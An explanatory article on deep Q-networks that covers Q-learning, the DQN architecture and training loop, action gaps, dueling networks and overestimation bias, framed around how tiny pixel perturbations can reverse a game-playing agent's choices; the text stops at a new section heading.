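# Deep Q-networks: how they estimate the value of actions, and why small input changes mislead them

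## Rewards, returns and Q-values

A deep Q-network is a neural network used to play a game or control some other process. It takes in what the player can see and outputs an estimate, for each available move, of how much reward will follow. A simple rule then picks the move with the highest estimate.

Such a network can play very well and still fail when its input changes slightly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trained one on Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, until it won every point. They then altered the picture before it reached the network, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. That is one step on the usual 256-step grey scale, too little for a person to notice. The same network lost every point. So slight a change can put the network's estimates of the actions'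 values in the wrong order. Explaining how requires knowing what those estimates mean and how far apart they normally are.

### The decision process

Q-networks belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent, the program that makes the choices, takes an action a. The environment then returns a number r, the reward, and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state and the average reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

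The state is the true situation, and the observation is what the agent receives of it. In Pong, the state includes where the ball is and which way it is moving, while the observation is a set of screen images. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, fed their networks the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels; a single image would not show the ball's direction. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees the state itself, and s is used for both. The distinction matters once someone tampers with the images, because this changes the observation but not the ball's actual position.

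A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on its observation. It may be deterministic, always choosing the same action for the same observation, or it may assign each action a probability.

The agent should maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) once for every step of delay.

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

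Gamma lies between 0 and 1. The agent counts only the next reward when gamma is near 0, and gives distant rewards almost full weight as gamma approaches 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 0.99 for their Atari agents in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. Atari games run at sixty frames a second and agents typically choose an action every four frames, so they make fifteen decisions a second. A point won one second from now therefore counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 86 per cent, of a point won at once, and a point a hundred decisions away counts for about 37 per cent. Experimenters usually report the undiscounted game score, so the quantity on which the network trains is close but not identical to the one in the results tables.

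The Q-value of a state and an action under a policy, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following that policy afterwards. The first action need not be one the policy would have chosen, so Q-values can be used to evaluate deviations from the policy. The optimal Q-value, Q\*(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the best possible policy from the second step on. An agent that knew Q\* could act optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q\* value in its current state (the greedy action).

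### A corridor with two cells

A corridor with two cells, A on the left and B on the right, illustrates these ideas. Moving right from A leads to B, and moving right from B ends the episode with a reward of 10. Moving left from B leads back to A, and moving left from A hits a wall, so the agent stays in A. All other rewards are zero, and gamma is 0.9.

The best policy is to go right. Going right from B gives a reward of 10 immediately, so Q\*(B,right) = 10. From A, the reward arrives one step later, so Q\*(A,right) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that moves left from A bumps into the wall and is still in A one step later. By definition, it plays optimally from then on, which is worth 9, so the one-step delay gives Q\*(A,left) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Moving left from B also puts the agent in A one step later, so Q\*(B,left) is 8.1 too.

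That calculation used a general rule. The return from now on is the first reward plus gamma times the return from the next step on. After the first action the agent plays as well as possible, so in the next state s′ it takes the action with the highest Q\*, and the return from there is on average max Q\*(s′,b), with the maximum running over all actions b. Averaging over the states that might follow gives the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

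Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q\*(s′,b) ]

Here E is the average over chance. Although Q\* appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. If the entries of any two tables of Q-values differ by at most 1, applying the right-hand side to each table gives results that differ by at most γ, because the rewards are the same for both and γ shrinks the rest. Repeating the operation therefore moves every starting table toward the same answer, Q\*. For any other table, the two sides differ somewhere, and the difference at a given state and action is called the Bellman error. It is convenient to measure because computing it doesn't require knowing Q\*.

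### Learning the table from experience

Bellman's methods from the 1950s and 1960s assumed that every transition probability and reward was already known. Christopher Watkins dropped that assumption. In a memoir on his university page (Watkins, *Turing Award 2025*), he recalls that on a flight home from California in 1987 he read a paper on learning to balance a pole, and that he then found the theory of decision processes in his employer's library. He recalls wondering whether a small animal living inside such a process, meeting one state at a time and not knowing the process's structure, could still learn the best policy, and how much it would have to remember.

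His answer, in the Cambridge thesis *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), was Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every state and action. After each step it corrects a single entry, the one for the action it has just taken:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves toward the value in square brackets. That value is one sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, calculated using the table's current entries because Q\* is unknown. Each update therefore changes the entry by α times the Bellman error for that experience.

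In the corridor, every entry starts at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the agent happens to walk straight to the exit twice.

In the first episode, the agent moves right from A. The reward is 0 and both entries for B are 0, so Q(A,right) stays at 0. The agent then moves right from B and receives 10, so Q(B,right) becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

In the second episode, moving right from A leads to B, where the highest Q-value is now 5. Q(A,right) becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25. Moving right from B again earns a reward of 10, so Q(B,right) rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5.

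The value spreads backwards from the reward, one cell per episode. Watkins's page has a picture of the same effect in a grid of 500 by 500 cells, where the learned values spread outward from the target in uneven fingers because the agent's random wandering reaches some cells before others.

Neither episode updated the entries for moving left, so they will stay at zero, when the correct value is 8.1, until the agent tries that move. This does no harm here, but in a bigger world the untried move might be the best one, so a learning agent has to take some actions that look inferior. Q-learning can still learn the values of perfect play when the agent acts half at random, because the update always uses the highest entry for the next state, whatever the agent does there.

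Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved when the procedure works. Watkins's thesis had only sketched a proof, and Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, had written to him to point out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1. Their theorem says that every entry tends to Q\* with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
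- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite.
- The agent stores the values in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each state and action.

The step sizes must shrink slowly enough for the entry to reach the correct value, but enough that random variation in the rewards does not keep changing it. A step size of 1/(i + 1) on the i-th try meets both requirements. The constant step size of 0.5 in the example fails the second, and works only because nothing in the corridor is random.

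Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step the agent has taken, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. To take an action in a state, the player deals from the top until a card with that state and action turns up, then flips a biased coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards that lay beneath it. On tails, the player goes on dealing. A player who reaches the bottom collects the table's starting value for that state and action. Watkins and Dayan showed that the agent's current table holds exactly the optimal Q-values for this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real environment, and its optimal values converge to Q\*.

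The last condition on the list fails for Pong. A single 84-by-84 image with 256 grey levels can take more than 10 to the power of 16,000 different forms, and no agent will see the same one infinitely often. A neural network therefore has to replace the table and estimate values for images it has never seen. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in something other than a table.

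### Large values, small differences

The table below shows the same corridor with gamma set to 0.99, as in the Atari agents. The best policy is unchanged, but the values in the table are different.

| Quantity | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*(B,right) | 10 | 10 |
| Q\*(B,left) | 8.1 | 9.801 |
| Q\*(A,right) | 9 | 9.9 |
| Q\*(A,left) | 8.1 | 9.801 |
| Difference in B | 1.9 | 0.199 |
| Difference in A | 0.9 | 0.099 |

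The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. In cell A it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.099, and all four values are now close to 10. The gap is small because the agent can correct a single wrong move at the next step. Bumping into the wall delays the reward by one step, which reduces its value by 1% when gamma is 0.99. The gap in cell A is always 1 − γ times the best value, whatever the size of the final reward. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 would multiply both the gap and the Q-values by 1,000.

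The agent's choice of action depends only on the order of the values, so adding 50 to every entry in the table would not change its behaviour. The values share a large common amount, which reflects how good the situation is whatever the agent does next, and differ by small amounts that determine which action it chooses.

Suppose the estimates are slightly off: Q(A,right) is 0.05 too low and Q(A,left) is 0.05 too high. With gamma at 0.9, the agent compares 8.95 with 8.15 and goes right. With gamma at 0.99, it compares 9.85 with 9.851 and goes left, so an error of half a per cent in each estimate has reversed the choice. Going left returns the agent to A, where the estimates are the same, so it goes left forever. Its actual return is 0, although every Q-value in its table for that state is nearly 10.

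The Q\* value of 9.801 for moving left doesn't reflect this collapse because it is the value of moving left once and then playing perfectly. An agent with a fixed, flawed table will instead repeat its mistake whenever it returns to the same state. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that is repeatedly offered cake. Each slice brings a small reward and an even chance of entering a permanently bad state, with the rewards set so that abstaining is slightly better. The Q-value of eating is the value of having one slice and then abstaining forever. An estimation error no larger than the action gap can therefore make the agent eat every time, which is the worst policy available.

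Bellemare and colleagues proposed changing the definition. In their "consistent" version of the Bellman equation, an action that leaves the agent in the same state is valued as if the agent would repeat it. In the corridor, this makes Q(A,left) equal to gamma times itself, so it must be 0. The gap in A rises to 9.9, and the best policy does not change. The narrow gap in A was therefore partly due to how Q\* is defined. However, Bellemare and colleagues were concerned with estimation errors and made no claim about deliberate interference with the input.

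Some gaps are large. If moving left from A dropped the agent down a shaft and ended the episode with no reward, Q\*(A,left) would be 0 at any gamma. Gaps are small when the agent can undo the move. In Pong, the agent makes fifteen decisions a second, so one wrong paddle movement hardly matters while the ball is at the far end. The next move matters much more in the few moments when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The agent also cannot recover from a long run of small mistakes in the same direction.

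### Learning a policy directly

Q-learning is a value-based method, which means it estimates values and derives the policy from them. Other methods adjust the policy directly. Their network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out well. Huang and colleagues compared deep Q-networks with two algorithms of this second kind, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). A3C also estimates values, using a "critic" that learns how good each state is, but the critic only guides training and does not choose actions.

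A policy network and a Q-network can have the same design. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) used one network design for four training algorithms. Under three of them the outputs were action probabilities, and under the fourth, the deep Q-network, they were Q-values. A policy network for the corridor could learn to give "right" a probability of 0.999 in cell A, because nothing in its task requires the two outputs to be close, but a Q-network that has learned the task perfectly must output 9.9 for "right" and 9.801 for "left".

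A softmax puts the Q-values on a common scale by turning them into probabilities in proportion to e raised to each value. Researchers who attack Q-networks often use one. Huang and colleagues did so to compute their attacks, because simply choosing the maximum gives no gradient to follow. For cell A, the softmax gives "right" 71 per cent when gamma is 0.9 but only 52.5 per cent when gamma is 0.99, even though the Q-values are exactly correct. These percentages depend on the scale of the rewards and do not measure robustness, but they show that the differences between moves can be a small part of a correct Q-network's output.

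### Perturbations and their budget

A perturbation is a change to the observation that does not change the true state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a car that plans its route from a satellite position reading. An error in the reading does not move the car, but it can cause the car to drive into a wall. In the corridor, an attacker could show the agent cell A whenever it stands in B. The agent would look up the values for A and move right, and the environment would end the episode with the reward of 10 because it uses the true cell. A perturbation does damage only when it changes the action, so this attack has no effect, since the best action is the same in both cells.

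An attacker free to alter the picture at will could simply blank the screen, which would teach nobody anything. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and allow only altered observations ŝ that lie within that distance of the real one. The usual distance is the infinity norm, the largest change to any single input value:

‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

If an attacker changes three pixels by +0.003, −0.004 and +0.001, the infinity norm of the perturbation is 0.004, the size of the largest change. The attacker's budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets every pixel move up or down by one grey level. Huang and colleagues also tried budgets as low as 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. At that budget, the altered picture becomes identical to the original when stored in the ordinary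 8-bit format.

Other norms model attackers with different limits. The 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the 2-norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Four images of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 input values. Changing each value by 1/255 gives a total change of about 111. Under the same 1-norm limit, an attacker could instead turn about 110 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. On one Pong frame, Huang and colleagues found that the most effective attack under a 1-norm limit was to paint a second ball below the real one, which a person would see at once.

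The infinity norm is the usual choice because a small budget under it guarantees that nobody can see the change. However, changes that exceed the budget can also be hard to see. For example, brightening a whole frame by five grey levels exceeds a budget of 1/255 by a factor of five, but a human player would hardly notice.

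## How a deep Q-network learns its values

### From a table to a network

Each Q-learning update changes only one entry in the table. If the ball in Pong moves one pixel to the right, the agent sees a new image whose entries still hold their starting values, however often it has seen the old one. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) rejected the table in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* because nothing the agent learns about one situation carries over to another.

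A neural network replaces the table with a formula that computes the Q-values from the image. The formula has a fixed number of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ (theta). The network uses the same weights for every image, so correcting the value for one image also changes the values for others, especially those that produce similar numbers inside the network. This lets the network estimate values for images it was not trained on, but correcting one estimate can make another worse, which cannot happen in a table.

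The idea had a mixed record before 2013. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had reached a superhuman level two decades earlier with a small neural network, but the same approach did less well at chess, Go and checkers. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, meaning its estimates never settle and may grow without limit, so most kept to simpler formulas applied to hand-designed features. In 2013, Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind trained their network directly on the screen images of seven Atari games. In February 2015 they published a larger version, tested on 49 games, in *Nature*. The description below follows this later paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, except where the text gives the date 2013.

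### From the screen to one number per action

An Atari screen is 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. Some objects appear only in even frames and others only in odd ones, because the console can draw only a few moving objects at once. The program therefore takes the higher of each pixel's values in the current and previous frames. It then discards the colour, shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent pictures to form the observation.

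The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. The 2013 version did not yet combine neighbouring frames. In Space Invaders, the lasers blinked in time with the skipped frames and did not appear in the agent's input, so Mnih and colleagues had to use every third frame for that game.

The first three layers of the network are convolutional. A filter in the first layer covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels across all four pictures and has one weight for each of those 256 values. The network multiplies the values by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. It then shifts the patch by four pixels and repeats this until it has covered the pictures. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that detects a ball in one corner also detects it in the others.

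| Layer | Filters or units | Numbers passed on | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 | none |
| First convolution | 32 filters, 8 × 8, shift 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 | 8,224 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters, 4 × 4, shift 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 = 5,184 | 32,832 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters, 3 × 3, shift 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
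| Output, for a game with 4 actions | 4 units | 4 | 2,052 |

The network has about 1.7 million weights, counting the constants. Nearly all of them are in the fully connected layer, where each of the 512 units has its own weight for each of the 3,136 incoming numbers.

The output layer gives one Q-value per action. Some earlier designs took the action as a further input and returned a single value, so the program had to run the whole network once for each action. With one output per action, a single run is enough. If h(s) stands for the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer, the output for action a is

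Q(s,a;θ) = w_a · h(s) + b_a

where w_a is a list of 512 weights belonging to that action and b_a is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the products. All the actions use the same h(s), so the difference between two Q-values depends on how their own weights differ.

### The training loop

Training runs as follows:

1. Start with random weights θ, an identical copy θ⁻ and an empty replay buffer, which is a store of past experience.
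2. Take a random action with a probability equal to the exploration rate. Otherwise, take the action with the highest Q(s,a;θ).
3. Record the reward r, clipped to lie between −1 and 1, and the next observation s′.
4. Store (s, a, r, s′) in the buffer, overwriting the oldest entry if the buffer is full.
5. Draw 32 entries from the buffer at random. For each one, compute the target y = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b;θ⁻), or y = r if the episode ended there.
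6. Adjust θ slightly so that Q(s,a;θ) moves toward y for those entries.
7. After every C updates, copy θ into θ⁻. Return to step 2.

The exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. The buffer held the last million frames, and gamma was 0.99. According to the documentation of CleanRL, an open-source set of reinforcement-learning programs, learning in the 2015 paper began after 50,000 steps, C was 10,000 and the learning rate was 0.00025. Mnih and colleagues trained a new network for each game with the same settings, which they had chosen by informal trials on five of the games.

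"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" reports training for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. These figures agree only if "frame" means one decision by the agent, which covers four frames on the screen. CleanRL lists the same training run as 200 million frames, a difference that matters when comparing papers.

Step 6 reduces a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is:

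L(θ) = E[ (r + γ max_b Q(s′,b;θ⁻) − Q(s,a;θ))² ]

Here E is the average over random draws from the buffer. The quantity inside the square is the Bellman error for one stored experience, computed with the copied weights in the target. If chance affects the reward or the next state, the targets for the same state and action vary. The loss then stays above zero even when every Q-value is correct, so it is not a direct measure of their accuracy.

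To reduce the loss, the program treats the target as a fixed number and changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α (y − Q(s,a;θ)) ∇Q(s,a;θ)

The gradient, ∇Q, is how fast the Q-value rises as each weight increases, and α is the learning rate. In a table, every entry is its own weight, so the gradient is 1 for the entry being updated and 0 for the others, and the formula becomes Watkins's update from the previous section. For the network, the program averages the change over the 32 sampled experiences, and a method called RMSProp rescales it for each weight according to the size of recent gradients. The program also limits the error, y − Q, to between −1 and 1 so that one surprising experience cannot move the weights far.

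### One update in numbers

A miniature Pong network with two hidden units instead of 512 shows what an update does. Its weights have just been copied into θ⁻. The hidden units give h(s) = (1, 0.5) for the current observation s and h(s′) = (1.2, 0.9) for the next observation s′. The output weights are (0.6, 0.2) for "up" and (0.4, 0.4) for "down", with no output constants.

The Q-values for s are therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 for "up" and 0.6 for "down". For s′ they are 0.9 and 0.84. The agent moves up and receives no reward, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the error is 0.891 − 0.7 = 0.191.

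With a learning rate of 0.1, the output weights for "up" change by 0.1 × 0.191 × (1, 0.5), to (0.6191, 0.20955). The weights for "down" stay the same because the agent did not take that action. The update also changes the earlier layers. If only the constants of the two hidden units can change there, they rise by 0.1 × 0.191 × (0.6, 0.2), or about 0.0115 and 0.0038. This shifts the hidden numbers for every observation on which those units are active.

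| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s,up) | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| Q(s,down) | 0.600 | 0.606 |
| Q(s′,up) | 0.900 | 0.939 |
| Q(s′,down) | 0.840 | 0.846 |

The update was meant to correct only Q(s,up), but all four values rose. Q(s′,up) rose most because the two observations have similar hidden numbers and those for s′ are larger.

This is why the algorithm needs the copied weights, known as the target network. The error against the frozen target of 0.891 has fallen from 0.191 to 0.159. If the program used the current weights for the target, the target would now be 0.99 × 0.939 = 0.930 and the error would be 0.198, larger than before the update. Repeating the update would push the estimate and the target up together. Mnih and colleagues describe this feedback as a cause of divergence. The target network slows the feedback but does not remove it, because the program eventually copies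 the new weights across. In real training, the buffer also holds experiences that start from s′, and these can pull its value back.

### Why the buffer helps

An agent that learned only from its latest experiences would train on long runs of nearly identical pictures. At fifteen decisions a second, 32 consecutive observations cover about two seconds of play, while a buffer of a million observations covers more than eighteen hours. Drawing at random from the buffer means that each update uses a varied set of situations and that the network can learn from the same experience many times.

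The buffer also weakens the feedback loop between the agent's behaviour and its training data. If moving left has the highest estimated value, the agent goes left, and its new data come mostly from the left-hand side. A small change in the values can then send it right, and the data shift too. Sampling at random from experience collected by many earlier versions of the agent smooths out these swings. Q-learning can use this old data for the same reason it can learn from random moves.

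Mnih and colleagues tested replay and the separate target network by training agents for 10 million frames with and without each, using three learning rates for every combination. They evaluated each agent every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score. Removing either part lowered performance. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own summary of the work, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) single out replay and report "a severe deterioration in performance" without it. The test runs lasted a fifth as long as the main ones, so they are better evidence about early learning than about final performance.

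### What an output means

The network's outputs are estimates of discounted, clipped reward. In a Pong example from the *Nature* paper, the ball is travelling toward the agent's paddle and the network gives every action a value of about 0.7. A moment later, "up" still has a high value, but "down" has fallen to −0.9 because the agent would now miss the ball and lose a point if it moved down. As the ball reaches the opponent's edge of the screen, the values of all the actions approach 1. The values can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities.

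The values estimate discounted, clipped future rewards rather than the final score. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the predicted value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when the ball was about to break through to the top, and over 23 once it had. The same kind of agent scores several hundred points in a game. With gamma at 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred decisions away add almost nothing to the value, and clipping counts every scoring event as at most 1. Even a reward of 1 at every step forever would give a value of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

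Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards because scores differ widely between games, and a common scale let them use one learning rate for all. But clipping also makes a large reward count the same as a small one. Suppose the agent can either hit a target worth 10 points at once or ignore it and hit one worth 500 points two decisions later. Without clipping, the options are worth 10 and 0.99² × 500 = 490. With clipping, they are worth 1 and 0.98, so a perfectly trained network would choose the 10 points and play the actual game badly. Pong is unaffected, because every point there already counts as 1 or −1.

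In games that count lives, training also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode. The outputs for those games therefore estimate the reward up to the next lost life, even though the game continues.

### Which values the training corrects

The loss is an average over stored experiences, so an observation affects it in proportion to how often the agent has seen it. Suppose the Bellman error is 0.1 on almost every experience but 5 on one in every 10,000. The average squared error is then about 0.0125, compared with 0.01 without the rare large error. The difference is easy to miss, but an error of 5 would be enough to reverse almost any choice in Pong. An observation that never enters the buffer has no influence on the loss, and its estimated value depends entirely on what the network has learned from other observations. A loss that used the worst error instead of the average would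 treat these cases differently.

The other restriction is that each stored experience contains one action, and the loss compares only that action's output with a target. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes the values of the other actions as untouched. Their output weights do stay the same, but their values can change when the shared layers change. Q(s,down) changed this way in the miniature network, even though there was no evidence about moving down.

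The agent also tries some actions far more than others. With 18 actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, it takes the greedy action in a given situation about 90.6 per cent of the time and each other action about 0.6 per cent. The policy changes during training, so the buffer contains a wider mixture of actions than these figures imply. Even so, the network usually has much more data about the action it values most highly than about the others, and the action gap depends on the value estimates for both.

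### Results on Atari

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues found that the network had higher average scores than earlier learning methods on all seven games. It also beat an expert human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but scored far below the human on Seaquest, with 1,705 points against 28,010. The researchers tracked the average of the highest Q-values over a fixed set of states. This average rose smoothly during training, while the game scores fluctuated. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to small changes in the weights that led the agent into quite different states.

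The 2015 network beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. To compare it with people, Mnih and colleagues set the score of random play at 0 per cent and that of a professional games tester at 100 per cent:

100 × (network score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The network scored above 75 per cent on 29 games, and the paper's claim of human-level play depends on that threshold. The tester had about two hours of practice on each game and played without sound. The network played each game 30 times and still took a random action 5 per cent of the time.

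Wang and colleagues later listed scores for 57 games. The table below gives the scores for eight of those games, percentages calculated from the scores, and the scores of Wang's dueling network.

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | DQN, per cent of human | Dueling network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 385.5 | 1,333 | 345.3 |
| Road Runner | 11.5 | 7,845 | 39,544 | 505 | 69,524 |
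| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 114 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 104 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,668.7 | 1,692.3 | 102 | 6,427.3 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 5,860.6 | 14 | 50,254.2 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 146.7 | 0.2 | 103.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,753.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

DQN's mean score over the 57 games was 227.9 per cent, and its median was 79.1 per cent. A few games like Breakout raise the mean. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must carry out a long plan before earning any reward, so an agent that explores by occasional random moves rarely gets one to learn from.

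An agent could score well on Atari games without being able to cope with unfamiliar situations, because the games are deterministic and it could memorise a sequence of moves from a familiar start. When Wang and colleagues started the games from 100 points taken from an expert's play, DQN's median score fell to 68.5 per cent. This modest drop suggests that the network had learned more than a fixed sequence, although all of these starting points still showed unaltered screens.

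### The dueling architecture

Many later studies of robustness use Wang's variant. It builds on the distinction, described in the previous section, between the large part that the Q-values share and the small differences that decide the action. The state value V(s) is the expected return from a state under the agent's policy, and the advantage A(s,a) is the Q-value of an action minus the state value.

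The convolutional layers stay the same. After them, the network divides into two streams with 512 hidden units each. One ends in a single number for the state value, and the other in one number per action for the advantages. With n actions, the network combines them as

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(s,b)

The last term is the average advantage. Without it, the network could add 5 to V and subtract 5 from every advantage without changing any Q-value, so training could not determine how to divide the Q-values between the two streams. Wang and colleagues found that simply adding the streams, without this term, worked poorly. In cell A of the corridor, with gamma at 0.99, the correct Q-values are 9.9 and 9.801. The value stream would output 9.8505, and the centred advantages would be 0.0495 and −0.0495. Subtracting the highest advantage instead of the average would make the value stream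 output 9.9, the true state value, but they found training more stable with the average.

The value stream adds the same amount to every action, so the greedy action depends only on the advantage stream. Learning about one action also changes the values of the others more than in the original design. If the stream outputs themselves are treated as the adjustable numbers, a step that raises the taken action's Q-value by 1 raises each of the others by about 0.49 in a game with 18 actions. This helps when most actions have similar consequences, because one experience then provides information about all of them.

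Wang and colleagues checked this in a small maze of three connected corridors, where they could calculate the exact Q-values. With five actions, the ordinary and dueling networks learned about equally fast. When the researchers added actions that did nothing, for a total of 10 or 20, the dueling network had the smaller error.

On Atari, they compared the dueling network with an ordinary network of similar size and the same training. Both used Double DQN, which changes the target to reduce the overestimation of values that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) had found in DQN. The dueling network did better on 43 of 57 games, with a median of 151.5 per cent of the human score, compared with 132.6 per cent for the ordinary network. From the human starting points, the medians were much closer, at 117.1 and 114.1 per cent. The improvement also varied between games. The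 dueling network scored nothing on Freeway, where the original DQN had done slightly better than the human tester.

Wang and colleagues also measured the action gaps in a network trained with Double DQN on Seaquest. The average gap was about 0.04, less than 0.3 per cent of the average state value of about 15. Small amounts of noise in the training updates could therefore reorder the actions and change the policy abruptly. They argue that the dueling network's separate advantage stream makes it robust to such noise, but they did not test what happens when someone alters the screen.

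### Value-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers soon used DQN as a component of stronger systems. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six separately published extensions and achieved the best Atari results of its time, both in final scores and in how much play the agent needed. Success on the games that DQN had done poorly on took longer. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020, when a system used a higher-level controller to guide learning in the different games.

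In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied how these methods behave as networks grow. They trained Q-networks with layers between 256 and 4,096 units wide. Each update used between 4 and 4,096 experiences, and there were between one and eight updates per step of new experience. The tasks were simulated robot movements, where actions are continuous quantities such as forces. A network cannot have one output for every possible action in these tasks, so a separate policy network proposes actions with high Q-values. The training still uses a replay buffer, a target network and a squared Bellman error.

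Fu and colleagues measured that error on the training data and on held-out experiences. Larger updates reduced the training error at every network size, but in networks 256 or 512 units wide they often failed to reduce the held-out error or even increased it. Wider networks could use much larger updates before this happened. The proposed explanation is that, as in the miniature example above, a small network has to use the same internal numbers for many situations, so fitting one target disturbs the values, and hence the targets, of others.

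To test this, they trained a second network only to imitate the first network's targets, without influencing them. When the first network was small, the imitator's held-out error stayed high even if the imitator was large. When the first network was 2,048 units wide, imitators of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets well. Most of the problem therefore came from the quality of the targets, and enlarging the network that fits them did little to fix it. The held-out experiences came from the same distribution as the training data, so the wide networks' lower error applies to the kinds of observations the agent already encounters.

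## How accurate the learned values are without an attack

Fu and colleagues measured held-out error by comparing a network's Q-values with targets from a copy of the same network, so the error can be small even when both are wrong. A more direct check is to let the agent play, add up the discounted rewards it collects from each state onwards, and compare the total with the network's estimate for that state. Researchers who did this with deep Q-networks found that the estimates were too high, by a very large amount in some games.

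An overestimated value does not always lead to a bad move. If all the values in a state are too high or too low by the same amount, the greedy action stays the same. The agent chooses a worse action only when errors give that action the highest value. In the corridor, adding 50 to every value would not change the agent's moves, but two small errors kept it walking into the wall because they changed which action had the highest value.

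### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose a state has four actions, each truly worth 10, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average. The highest estimate is 9 if all four errors are negative, which happens one time in 16, and 11 otherwise. The highest estimate therefore averages 10.875, although no action is worth more than 10. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its targets.

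Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this bias for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −u and u. The probability that all m errors lie below some number x is ((u + x)/2u)^m, and from this the average of the largest error is

u (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The bias is a third of u for two actions, 0.6u for four and about 0.89u for the 18 actions of a full Atari controller. It disappears when one action is better than the rest by more than 2u, because the errors then can't change which estimate is highest. Overestimation is therefore worst when the actions' true values are close together.

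The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Noise, too little data or a badly fitting network can produce such errors.

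This bias accumulates during training. If every state has an average bias b and taking the maximum adds a further c, the targets are too high by γ(b + c). The bias therefore grows until b equals γc/(1 − γ), which is 99c when γ is 0.99. For example, if four actions are equally good and their estimates have errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.06 and the final bias is about 6. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all actions are equally good in every state and that errors of the same size keep arising.

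### How an error of level becomes an error of order

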